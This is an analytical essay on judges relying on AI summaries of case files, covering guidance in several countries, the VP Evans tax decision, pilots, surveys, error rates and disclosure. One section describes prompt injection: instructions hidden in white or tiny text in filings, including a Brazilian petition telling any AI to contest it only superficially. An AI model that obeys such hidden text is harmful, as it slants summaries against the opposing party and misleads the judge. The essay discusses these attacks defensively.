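The English guidance rightly warns that AI output may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading or out of date". The evidence is strongest for "incomplete", but the guidance addresses that risk least. On summaries, it calls only for accuracy, as do the New Zealand and Hong Kong guidelines. A judge could check every sentence of a summary that omits a dissent, find no mistake and have followed that advice. The New South Wales duty to check for completeness as well as accuracy fits the evidence better.

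The warning about invented cases still applies when a judge asks a question without attaching the text. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which legal research tools that search a database hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. The rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

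Given the Italian results, the warning about fake cases is less important when the AI summarises a judgment that the judge has attached. English judges who focus on finding fake cases in such a summary would be looking for the error that is easiest to catch.

The English advice against using AI for legal research is starting to look outdated. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a follow-up to the 2025 report, tested ChatGPT and three specialist products on 200 American research questions. The AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). This is compatible with the figures on invented citations, because a tool can be right more often than a lawyer and still cite a nonexistent case when it is wrong.

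The guidance's line on large bodies of text does not mention that summaries tend to get worse as files get longer, although saving time on long files is the main attraction of these tools. The guidance could advise judges to summarise a long file one document at a time and to ask the tool for page references.

There is least evidence on the material that matters most in a trial. Piccioli and colleagues tested published judgments, and the Vals figures for transcripts come from 30 questions about six documents. None of these studies tested Copilot on English witness statements. The judiciary has run its own pilots. Publishing the error rates from those pilots, with omissions counted separately from invented content, would help judges more than another general warning about accuracy.

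## May a judge rely on a summary instead of reading the documents?

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales requires judges to read the underlying documents even if they have a summary. The Supreme Court of Victoria takes a similar position on evidence and submissions, as does the County Court of Victoria, according to Hall & Wilcox. Critics of AI summaries say that a judge who must read everything gains little from one, and that a judge who reads only the summary has delegated part of the decision. Supporters reply that a summary helps a judge get started on a large file and recall it months later, and that judges already use clerks' notes and barristers' outlines.

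### How much a judge has to read

Courts considered a similar question long before AI, in cases about officials who settle disputes. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped their fees. They alleged that he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear". But the court accepted that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence for him.

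Thirty years later the Privy Council heard *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board*. A committee had held a hearing about which factories certain dairy farmers should supply, and the board adopted its report, which did not set out the evidence. The farmers won, but the judges added that an accurate summary might sometimes be enough if it adequately disclosed the evidence and arguments to the people deciding.

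Both cases concerned public bodies, and a trial judge has less excuse for not hearing the case. Still, under *Jeffs*, a summary must be accurate and leave out nothing important before anyone can rely on it. To know that it meets this standard, someone must have read the documents. A clerk who writes a summary has read them, but if AI wrote it, perhaps nobody has.

In practice, the duty to read does not extend to every page. In a large civil case the parties may submit thousands of pages, and in London's Commercial Court they give the judge a reading list with an estimated reading time. Documents that nobody mentions at trial normally play no part in the decision. A sensible interpretation of "underlying documents" in the English rule is the documents the parties rely on and any others the judge intends to use.

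The Victorian wording also leaves some room for relying on a summary. The last item on the Supreme Court of Victoria's list of what a summary cannot replace is fact-finding "when that is called for", and it is unclear whether those words limit only the fact-finding or the reading as well. If they limit both, a judge who is only setting a timetable could work from a chronology. The Victorian Law Reform Commission had recommended banning AI from judicial decision-making while leaving supportive uses open, so the court had to decide how to classify summaries. It treated them as a supportive use, with the duty to read the documents as a condition.

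### What a summary offers a judge who still has to read

Judges in large cases rarely read the file once, from start to finish, and then decide, so the critics' argument is weaker for those cases. Suppose a judge hears a dispute about a defective factory roof over three weeks in March and writes the judgment in June. The architect gave evidence on days 2, 3 and 11. A summary could collect what she said about drainage in one place, with references, and a chronology could put her emails next to the builder's invoices. If reading the file takes 20 hours and finding passages again takes another six, these aids could shorten the six hours while the judge still spends 20 hours reading the file.

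Rodriguez (2025), an American federal judge, tried AI tools on a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence. He notes that summaries of transcripts and depositions are already a standard way to organise testimony, but accepts that AI summaries can handle some types of information poorly.

Others support using AI because delay harms the public. Lawyers Weekly's *Supreme Court refuses to be left behind on AI* reports that Victoria's Chief Justice Niall sees cost and delay as a threat to access to justice and wants AI adopted to reduce them. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reports that Justice Jill Presser of Ontario's Superior Court told a June 2026 webinar that the justice system owes it to the public to explore the technology. Neither argument justifies skipping the documents, and a court that still requires judges to read them should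 expect modest savings.

A summary is more doubtful as a starting point for reading a file. At the same webinar, Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal for Ontario cited studies in which people who turned to AI before trying to understand a subject themselves understood the problem poorly and did not remember the answers. People who used AI to test work they had already done produced better results, and Lauwers wants judges to use it this way. The self-assessment grid from Quebec's courts also puts the judge's own analysis first.

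A judge who uses a summary delegates more of the decision if she does not also read the documents. Law360 Canada describes a court ruling that decision-makers must write their own reasons and may not leave this to AI, a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff. A judge who reads only a summary could still comply with that rule by writing every word of the reasons herself. But if a file contains 30 emails and the summary mentions 12, the summary determines which emails she weighs. A judge who goes on to read all 30 has delegated very little. A duty to read the documents therefore does more to prevent delegation than a ban on AI drafting would. Even Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, by a commentator who is increasingly optimistic about AI in public administration, recalls an earlier warning about the "lazy decision-maker".

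### Salyzyn on "merely assistive" uses

Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised the question in the title of her October 2026 column, *Summarize This?*. She had explained her caution in an earlier Slaw column, *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*. She argued that courts worry about two dramatic dangers, fake material from litigants and machines that take over the judge's role, and tend to treat everything else as low-risk help that needs little scrutiny. Small errors and biases can then build up unnoticed, like rust, so she calls these risks "corrosive".

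One of Salyzyn's examples is a factual summary that a judge copies, in whole or in part, into a judgment. The summary might contain invented facts, but she is at least as concerned about its vocabulary. She cites research on reference letters in which ChatGPT used nouns such as "expert" and "integrity" for men and was more likely to call women a "beauty" or a "delight". A judge who checks a summary line by line might find nothing false in it and still get an impression of a witness that the evidence does not support. Salyzyn doubts that human oversight would easily fix this.

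Her discussion of AI transcripts adds a second reason for doubt. A doctor reviewing an AI transcript will remember whether the patient mentioned seeing an alien, but may not remember whether the pain started in the foot or the calf. A judge would probably check the recording before quoting a passage, but would not check the passages she does not quote, and an error in one of those can still affect her general view of the witness. The same applies to a summary, which is a problem for guidance that asks judges to verify only what they rely on.

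Salyzyn asks for more awareness of AI's subtle risks, caution even with uses far from the decision, and better tests of bias and accuracy. She does not want courts to avoid AI.

The reference letters are weak evidence about summaries, because a model writing a letter from a short request has far more freedom than one condensing a document. A closer test supports her, though. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman took the real case notes of 617 people receiving care in England, switched the sex of each person, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma tended to make the men's needs sound more serious, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. The bias can therefore occur in summaries, depending on the model, and a court can check for it by running the same swap on old transcripts before it approves a tool.

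### Is an AI summary like a clerk's memorandum?

Judges who defend AI summaries often compare them with work that clerks and barristers have always done. The comparison is only partly valid.

| | Clerk's memorandum | Barrister's summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has read the documents | The clerk | The barrister | Possibly nobody |
| Who answers for a mistake | The clerk to the judge, and the judge to the public | The barrister, to the court and a regulator | The judge |
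| How weaknesses come to light | The judge gets to know the clerk | The opponent points them out | Tests on many documents, or the judge's own checks |
| What a question produces | An account of what the clerk read and thought | An answer that the opponent can contest | New text, which needs checking in turn |
| Whose side it may favour | Normally nobody's | The client's | Nobody's by design, but training or hidden text can slant it |

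Mach reports that the second edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance groups AI with law clerks, translation software and grammar checkers for purposes of accountability. Under the guidance, judges typically have no duty to disclose that they used any of these aids, and where AI gives only administrative, organisational or editorial help, the judge alone is responsible for the work. This settles who is responsible, but it does not make the aids equally reliable, since judges do not use grammar checkers to find out what a witness said. A clerk who skimmed an appendix also has a reason to admit it that AI lacks, because her job and reputation depend on the judge's trust.

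A court can find a tool's weaknesses by running it on hundreds of old files and counting the errors, which nobody does with a clerk. But the results apply only to the model tested, and the supplier may replace it. A judge who learns in spring that a tool confuses two companies with similar names therefore cannot assume that it still does so in autumn, or that it has no new faults.

A judge can question either a clerk or an AI tool about a summary. A clerk who is asked "Was there anything odd in the bank statements?" can mention things they noticed but did not write down. The tool has no unwritten observations to draw on, but it can go through the statements again in seconds. The best questions for a tool are therefore ones whose answers the judge can check in the documents, such as which pages mention a payment to the brother-in-law.

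A barrister's summary may be the most partisan of the three, but it is the only one read by an opponent, who has every reason to find the mistakes. A judge who has used AI to make a chronology could get some of the same protection by sending it to both sides and asking for corrections.

The comparison with clerks does not hold if the clerk has used AI too. The Supreme Court of Victoria therefore asks its judges to give staff clear directions on AI and on how much staff must disclose. Without such directions, a judge might trust a memorandum because a careful clerk's name is on it, when the clerk has only tidied up an AI tool's output.

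### Can a summary sway a judge who has read everything?

A judge who fulfils the duty to read the documents might still interpret them in light of the summary, particularly if the judge read the summary first. Experiments on anchoring suggest that professional training gives only limited protection against this.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 American federal magistrate judges. In one exercise, the judges read about a road accident that had left the victim in a wheelchair and decided how much compensation to award. Some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was plainly hopeless, but the judges who read about it awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

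In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All of them could see the scans, so access to the source did not prevent these errors.

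Studies of working judges have found much smaller effects. Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied nearly 1,900 first hearings after arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected hearings, the judge received a score estimating the risk that the defendant would reoffend or fail to return to court. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such scores, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how responses vary between judges.

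Reliance is also hard to measure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a model in which a judge's responsiveness is the probability that she follows an algorithm when it disagrees with the decision she would otherwise have made. Suppose that she and the algorithm would agree anyway in 70% of cases, and that she follows it in a fifth of the rest. They will agree in 76% of cases (70% + 0.2 × 30%), but the algorithm will have changed her decision in only 6%. The model also allows for judges who become more responsive as they see recommendations in more of their cases. If real judges behave this way, an experiment that gives them AI advice in half their cases will understate its influence in a court that gives it in every case.

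None of these experiments tested summaries. Risk scores and scan categories are single answers that a judge or radiologist can accept or reject. A descriptive summary recommends no outcome, so it may influence the reader less towards one. But its influence may also be harder to resist, because there is no specific suggestion to reject. A judge can notice that a score of 5 seems too high, but she is less likely to notice that she sees a case as being about late payment because the summary began with it.

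Courts could test this cheaply by giving a group of judges the same closed case and the same AI summary, which would omit one fact that matters to the outcome. Half would read the summary before the file and half after it. If the judges who started with the summary gave that fact less weight, reading the file would not have undone the summary's influence. Until someone runs such a test, the radiology results are a good enough reason to read the file first when there is time.

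### Why hidden text can distort a summary

A party can also try to influence a summary by hiding words in a document it files, for example in white letters on a white page or in letters too small to notice. Software that extracts text from a file usually ignores how the words look, so the hidden words reach the model in the same form as the rest. The model has no fully reliable way to tell the judge's request from the contents of the document, so if the hidden words are an instruction, the summary may favour that party or leave out the weak parts of its case. If they are presented as ordinary facts, the summary may report something that appears on no visible page.

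Two cases in 2026 made this a practical concern. In May a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction in a petition, telling any AI system to contest it only superficially. The court's own AI tool, Galileu, flagged and blocked the text, according to Salyzyn's Slaw column *Shadow AI* (2026). In August a litigant without a lawyer tried something similar in Connecticut, using three-point white text. That court did not use AI. CBA National's *Evolving use and misuse* (2026) reports that the judge noticed the odd white space on the page.

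Salyzyn worries most about judges who summarise pleadings with tools the court has not approved, because a court cannot add a protective filter like Galileu's to a tool it doesn't know about. She accepts that most lawyers and litigants would never try to manipulate a summary, but points out that a successful attempt could change the result of a case without anyone knowing.

Without technical help, a judge can make white or tiny letters visible by copying all the text on a page into a plain document. The judge can also print the page and scan it again, which removes most of these letters but loses some accuracy. Filters are useful but can miss wording that their designers did not foresee. Reading the document lets the judge see when a summary is oddly kind to one side, even though it does not reveal the hidden words. The English judiciary similarly links its warning about white text to judges'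 personal responsibility for what appears in their name.

### How to check a summary

The English guidance requires an accuracy check but does not describe one. A full check of an AI summary of a case file could go like this.

1. **List the sources.** The judge notes which documents the tool received and confirms that it could read all of them. A scanned statement may have produced no text at all, and its absence will not show in the summary.
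2. **Get references.** Every statement in the summary should have a page and paragraph number. If the tool cannot supply them, the judge has to search for each point, and it may be quicker to do without the summary.
3. **Check each statement.** The judge opens the page and asks whether it supports the statement, who is speaking, and how certain they were. She also reads a little before and after, in case the witness corrected herself.
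4. **Look for omissions.** Without looking at the summary, the judge lists what the decision depends on, such as each thing the claimant has to prove, each defence and each witness's main point, and then looks for them in the summary. Next she turns to the pages that the summary never cites. If its references cover 60 pages out of 300, most of the omissions are probably in the other 240.
5. **Sample only if a full check is impossible.** The judge picks statements and uncited pages at random, because she will otherwise tend to pick the ones that look suspicious.
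6. **Record the check.** A short note gives the date, the tool, the instruction, the documents, what she checked and any errors. It can stay with her private notes. If every judge in a court kept one, the court could also count the errors and learn how far to trust the tool.

Checking a sample of a summary's statements gives less assurance than most people expect. A judge who checks 30 random statements and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%, because a tool that was wrong one time in ten would still pass this check about 4% of the time (0.9^30). When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of statements checked. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 statements with no errors, which is more than most summaries contain.

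Omissions are even harder to catch. Suppose a summary leaves out something important that appears on five pages of a 500-page file. A judge who reads 50 pages at random has a 41% chance of opening at least one of the five, and she then has to recognise that it matters.

A complete check also takes time. Checking 200 statements at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, not counting the search for omissions. Reading 300 pages at two minutes a page takes ten hours. The critics are therefore right that a properly checked summary saves little or no time for a judge who has not read the file.

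A judge who has already read the file can check a summary more easily. She will recognise most correct statements at a glance, stop at the wrong ones, and notice if a witness is missing. This is a reason to make the summary after reading, when it helps her recall the file and write the judgment. If she needs help at the start, she could ask the tool for an index of the documents, with dates, authors and page numbers. An index is quick to check, and it helps her start reading without giving her an account of the case.

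## How have judges and tribunals used AI summaries, and must they say so?

Judges rarely reveal that they have used an AI summary, and few rules require them to. The fullest account from England is an August 2025 tax decision in which the judge explained what he had summarised, how he had checked the output and why he was telling the parties. Most other evidence comes from pilots, surveys and two American orders that judges withdrew after their staff had used AI.

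### The summaries in VP Evans

*VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* [2025] UKFTT 1112 (TC) is a decision of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the UK tax authority, HMRC. Eleven linked appeals concerned about £15 million of capital gains tax on gains that trusts had made while resident in New Zealand or Mauritius. The taxpayers wanted HMRC to hand over five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall decided their request without a hearing, from five written submissions and their attachments. He ordered HMRC to search again for four of the categories, two of them narrowed, and refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

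McNall's decision ends with a postscript on the use of AI. He used it mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. The tool was evidently Copilot Chat, since he describes that product's security just before explaining how he used AI. Brendan McGurk, a barrister, reads the decision the same way. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, he found the postscript more remarkable than the ruling itself.

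McNall thought the case well suited to AI because it was a self-contained procedural matter. The parties had put their positions entirely in writing, he had heard no evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He also cited a 2024 practice direction from the Senior President of Tribunals, which encourages tribunals to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions quickly.

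He told the parties that he had used AI, although he noted that judges need not generally describe their preparatory work. Telling them seemed appropriate "in this case", the first in which he had "grasped the nettle" of using it.

The table measures each step against the April 2025 guidance, which was in force at the time, and the October version that replaced it.

| Step | What McNall did | April 2025 guidance | October 2025 guidance |
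|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Used the judiciary's secured assistant | Met | Met |
| Choosing a task | Summarised submissions and attachments | Met; summarising is a listed use | Met |
| Checking | Satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate | Met for accuracy; he does not mention omissions | Same |
| Reading the documents | Listed the documents he had "considered" | No express duty | Probably met |
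| Legal research | Did none with AI | Met | Met |
| Taking responsibility | Called himself the decision-maker | Met | Met |
| Telling the parties | Explained his use in the decision | More than the guidance asks | More than the guidance asks |

McNall slightly overstates the guidance when he writes that it "mandated" Copilot Chat. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) wrote only that the April text "introduces" the tool.

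The lack of any statement about omissions matters more, because the outcome depended on details that a summary could easily leave out. McNall doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents for 2002 that were not on HMRC's list, and partly because letters from 2009 and 2011 appeared to contradict what HMRC was said to have claimed. A summary without those two points could have been accurate in every sentence and still have made the search look adequate. McNall mentions both, so either the summaries included them or he found them in the documents himself.

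His statement that he had heard no evidence is also slightly overstated. No witness appeared, but he refers to "some evidence" in the extracts of letters that the taxpayers relied on. If Copilot summarised the attachments, it summarised evidence as well as argument.

The phrase "first-draft" suggests that some of the AI's wording remained, after editing, in the decision's account of each side's case. Quebec's guidelines allow this in principle for a descriptive summary that the judge has verified and reworked. But they exclude identifiable data, and these submissions concerned named taxpayers, so a Quebec judge could not have put them into an AI tool.

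Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) presents McNall's decision as an example of the approach judges may take. It is a favourable example because he had only five submissions to check, both sides had barristers, and each side had answered the other in writing, so a point missing from one summary would probably have appeared in another. A judge with 3,000 pages of medical records has none of these advantages.

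### What the English courts have tried

In his 2026 speech on privilege, Birss described uses of the secure Copilot, such as checking finished judgments and producing transcripts, but these barely involve summaries. In *Judging AI*, Rozenberg quotes a part-time judge who called the tool "not very adept", probably because of limits on the information it can access. This judge mainly uses AI for feedback on the tone, consistency and readability of judgments already published.

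According to Rozenberg, Birss is thought to be the first senior judge to have put an AI-generated paragraph in a judgment. In 2023 Birss said publicly that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he knew well, and had used the answer because it matched what he was about to write. He attached no source, so the only check was his own knowledge. That was a strong check because he is a specialist, but it would be weak for a judge new to the subject.

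The judiciary's pilots have gone further. According to Rose, they covered summarisation, chronology-building, document analysis, transcription, redaction and administrative work. They also tested how much human checking the tools needed, which largely determines whether a summary saves time. The Position Statement, as reported by Rose, says the lessons shaped the judiciary's policy. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports how many judges took part, what they summarised or how often the summaries were wrong.

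The courts service is at an earlier stage. In April, HMCTS (2026) listed "case summarisation" among four uses of AI it was exploring, along with transcription support, AI search and anonymisation. It plans to start small, test and then expand. The plan does not specify who would read the summaries, which matters because a clerk who uses one to send a file to the right office can do far less harm than a judge who uses one to prepare for trial.

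In June 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced plans for AI assistants in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). Officials describe them as digital paralegals that would summarise documents, research precedents and manage case files, according to Scottish Legal News. Ministers hope to save thousands of hours of preparation and reduce the backlog of trials, and promise "highly controlled" tests before any wider use. Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, asked for clear guidance on using the tools to help judges and lawyers, not replace them.

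AI summaries carry a particular risk in the Crown Court, where the jury decides the facts but the judge normally reminds jurors of the evidence before they retire. If the judge prepared that reminder from an AI summary that left out part of the defendant's account, the reminder could leave it out too. The defence barrister would be in court to object, but most uses of a judge's private summary lack that safeguard.

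The government has not filled the gap in published results. In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI tools in the courts. In a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the justice minister Baroness Levitt pointed to the judiciary's own procedures and published guidance.

### What Canadian courts reported

In mid-April 2026 the magazine Canadian Lawyer sent questions to 51 Canadian courts, and 21 responded. *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* (Mach, 2026) reports that only three had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

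The British Columbia and Yukon Courts of Appeal share clerks, who may consult CanLII's AI summaries but not cite them. The clerks may also use a CanLII search tool that turns a plain question into search terms and returns a list of cases rather than a written analysis. Both permissions encourage clerks to open the judgment, where a mistake in the summary would be apparent.

The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal publishes AI summaries of its own decisions. It tested a closed tool from Lexum between November 2024 and March 2025 and then adopted it permanently. During the pilot, the court published a summary only after the judge who had chaired the panel approved it. That judge is probably the best person to check the summary, because they know which points decided the appeal and can notice if one is missing. The drawback is that a busy senior judge has to read every summary.

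Quebec's two highest courts got different results from their experiments with AI. Some Court of Appeal judges tested legal AI products for several weeks, and their concerns led the court to bar judges, clerks and other staff from using them at the time. The Superior Court ran a longer pilot with 22 volunteer judges from December 2025 to March 2026. The judges used nine assistants, built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, that could draw only on approved legal texts and could not browse the web. The court did not let the judges draft rulings with these tools.

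Participants mostly used the tools to revise text (89% of respondents), translate (63%) and help with drafting (63%). Mach does not list summarising among the most frequent uses. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions, or about one in 90 at most. That figure counts only the inventions that somebody noticed and recorded, and a tool has less opportunity to invent when it rewords a judge's own paragraph than when it condenses a file. The percentages are consistent with about 19 people answering, so they show little beyond how a small group of volunteers felt. The court also noted that a tool's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the platform, so these results may soon be out of date.

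### How many American judges use AI summaries?

Few American federal judges seem to use AI for summaries, although most have tried it in their work. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* and received 112 responses. Of the respondents, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026).

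| Use by the judges themselves | Share |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Document review | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines or chronologies | 5.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |

The 7.3% represents about eight people. Even if the judges who replied were typical, the true share across the federal judiciary could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. They may not have been typical, since judges with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. Some may also have under-reported their use. "Document review" could include summarising, so some summarising may have been counted under that category.

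American judges use AI most for legal research, which the English judiciary's guidance does not recommend, and rarely for summaries, which it lists as potentially useful. This is probably because the tool they used most was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database they already had. LawNext reports that judges clearly prefer specialist products of that kind.

One judge who uses AI to summarise transcripts and long documents, and to find specific testimony in them, wrote that it is "a huge time saver". Another allows staff to use AI only within the legal research services Westlaw and Lexis, and only to condense very large quantities of material. About a fifth of judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers, and nearly a quarter have no official policy.

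Several judges were unsure what their staff do with AI. One told the researchers about a clerk who had written a memorandum and then, out of curiosity, asked AI for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake, but this caused no harm because the clerk had already done the work.

### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. According to the judges, staff had used AI to summarise the docket (the court's register of a case and the documents filed in it) for only one of the orders.

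Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary order on 20 July 2025 in a challenge to a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. In a letter for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", and had entered no confidential material. The state's lawyers complained that the order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that do not appear in the state law. Wingate replaced the order three days later.

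These mistakes are about the case itself, and a person with the documents open could have found them in minutes. Wingate does not say whether the clerk gave Perplexity the filings or let it search for them. If it searched, it may have drawn on news reports and its training as much as on the record, and the clerk would not have had a clear set of sources for the summary.

The other order came from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a securities claim against the pharmaceutical company CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and without telling anyone. He does not mention any summary of the case file. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants and to earlier judgments,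 and described courts as refusing to dismiss claims that they had in fact dismissed.

Faulty summaries of case law probably contributed, even if nobody had asked for a summary. A report that a court let a claim continue, when the court threw it out, summarises the judgment wrongly. The usual check that each cited case exists would not have caught this error.

Both judges blamed their offices for releasing an early draft before the usual review. That explains how the errors became public, but it leaves open whether the review would have caught them. The changes they made were different:

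- Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.
- Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. It covers legal research and the drafting of opinions and orders, and applies to clerks and interns. He also tightened the review of drafts.

Wingate's printed cases should expose an invented judgment and let him check any description of a case against its text. They won't reveal an invented party, so the second clerk has to check the draft against the docket as well as read it for sense. Neals's ban addresses the cause, but the intern had already ignored his oral ban and the school's own rules against AI. A written rule is easier to enforce, though somebody still has to notice the breach.

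Other judges and law professors thought that Neals's response went too far and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Both orders predate the federal judiciary's interim guidance of 31 July 2025, so the judges could not have relied on it.

A fair comparison should also count the errors courts make without AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 Los Angeles debt cases that creditors had won by default, usually because the debtor never responded. About 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have granted judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

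Worledge and colleagues then worked with court attorneys and judges on an assistant for these cases. It checks a file against a fixed list of legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations and tables from the original documents. This is much safer than asking a tool to synthesise a docket. If the file contains no proof that the debtor received the claim, the assistant has a specific check for that, whereas a free-form summary might not mention it. However, the audit measured the courts' errors, so its figures don't show how often the assistant is wrong.

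### Must judges tell the parties?

Most of these systems do not require judges to disclose that they used an AI summary. Judges in England and Wales generally do not have to describe their research or preparatory work, and an AI summary for the judge's own use counts as preparation. In the speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI*, Birss adds that using AI is a matter for the individual judge.

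Under the Canadian Judicial Council's October 2026 text, individual judges typically need not disclose their use of AI, but courts as institutions must be open about which tools they use and how. According to Mach, courts should be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and secured each system, what it does and who oversees it.

U.S. federal courts give judges more discretion over disclosure. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes guidance under which users of AI should consider whether to disclose its use and to whom, taking account of ethics rules, local practice and confidentiality. A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the guidance.

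| Judiciary | Judge's own use | Other disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2025 | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Judiciary publishes its guidance and Position Statement |
| Canadian Judicial Council, 2026 | Not typically required | Courts must be open about their tools |
| US federal courts, 2025 | Consider whether and to whom to disclose | Courts encouraged to define tasks for approved tools |
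| California, 2025 | Judges should consider disclosing AI used to create content for the public | Court policies must require disclosure when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output |
| New South Wales, 2024 | No duty in the judges' guidelines | Staff must tell the judge |
| Council of Europe guidelines | Use in judicial work and drafting must be transparent | Traceability is among the matters courts must consider |

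The Council of Europe's wording is the broadest, but the transparency it calls for could mean a sentence in each judgment or a notice on a court's website. Even California's standard would not cover most summaries, because it applies to content for the public, not a judge's private notes.

Parties often have heavier disclosure duties than judges. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, Canada's Federal Court has since 2024 required parties to disclose AI-generated content. The Canadian Judicial Council does not typically ask the same of judges. The difference makes sense because parties file documents to persuade someone else, while a judge's notes are for the judge's own use. This justification is weaker when the judge copies an AI summary into the written reasons, because its wording then affects the losing party.

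### The case for and against telling them

The best reason for judges to tell the parties about an AI summary is that the parties know the file and can spot omissions. The taxpayers in Evans would have noticed immediately if a summary had left out their eight missing documents, while a judge checking alone would have to reread the file to find the gap. Openness may also support public confidence, since people will probably take the use of AI better if they learn about it from a judge's explanation than from a newspaper.

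The timing of a judge's disclosure matters. McNall explained his use of AI in the decision itself, so the parties could do nothing about a faulty summary except appeal. Had he sent them the summaries beforehand, they could have corrected a mistake before it affected the decision. But that would also have given two teams of barristers another document to argue about, in a dispute he was trying to decide quickly and cheaply.

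One argument against disclosure is that judges have long kept their notes and their clerks' memoranda private, so that they can think freely and change their minds. The parties also learn very little from a bare statement that the judge used AI, because it does not show which documents the tool summarised, whether the judge read them too, or what the tool left out. The statement might still encourage a losing party to blame the tool for the result, and judges who expect that reaction have a reason to avoid useful tools or to keep quiet about using them.

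It is also becoming difficult to decide which uses of AI judges should disclose. Wingate and Neals both mention that their staff routinely use citation-checking software that contains AI, and Neals describes AI in common research tools as unavoidable. A duty to disclose every use would soon put the same sentence in every judgment, and readers would ignore it.

A narrower duty of disclosure avoids most of these problems. Judges could tell the parties when they take wording for their reasons from an AI summary of contested evidence, and name the documents it covered. They would not have to disclose a summary used only to find a page again. The Canadian approach is also useful, because litigants learn more from an error rate across hundreds of files than from one judge's assurance about one case. It works only if the courts publish the figures.

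### What an appeal court could do about a wrong summary

An appeal court reviews the decision and normally never sees the judge's notes, so it is likely to intervene over a wrong summary only if the error shows in the judge's reasons or order. Whether AI, a clerk or the judge made the mistake usually makes little difference.

Courts and tribunals in England can correct an accidental slip, such as a wrong date or a misspelt company name, without an appeal. In both American cases, the judge replaced the order in response to a lawyer's letter or motion.

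A party who wanted to challenge the Evans decision had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal. Appeals from that tribunal go to the Upper Tribunal and are limited to points of law, but some factual mistakes qualify. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it caused unfairness. Ordinarily, the judge must have got an existing fact wrong, the correct fact must be uncontentious and verifiable, the party appealing must not have been responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning.

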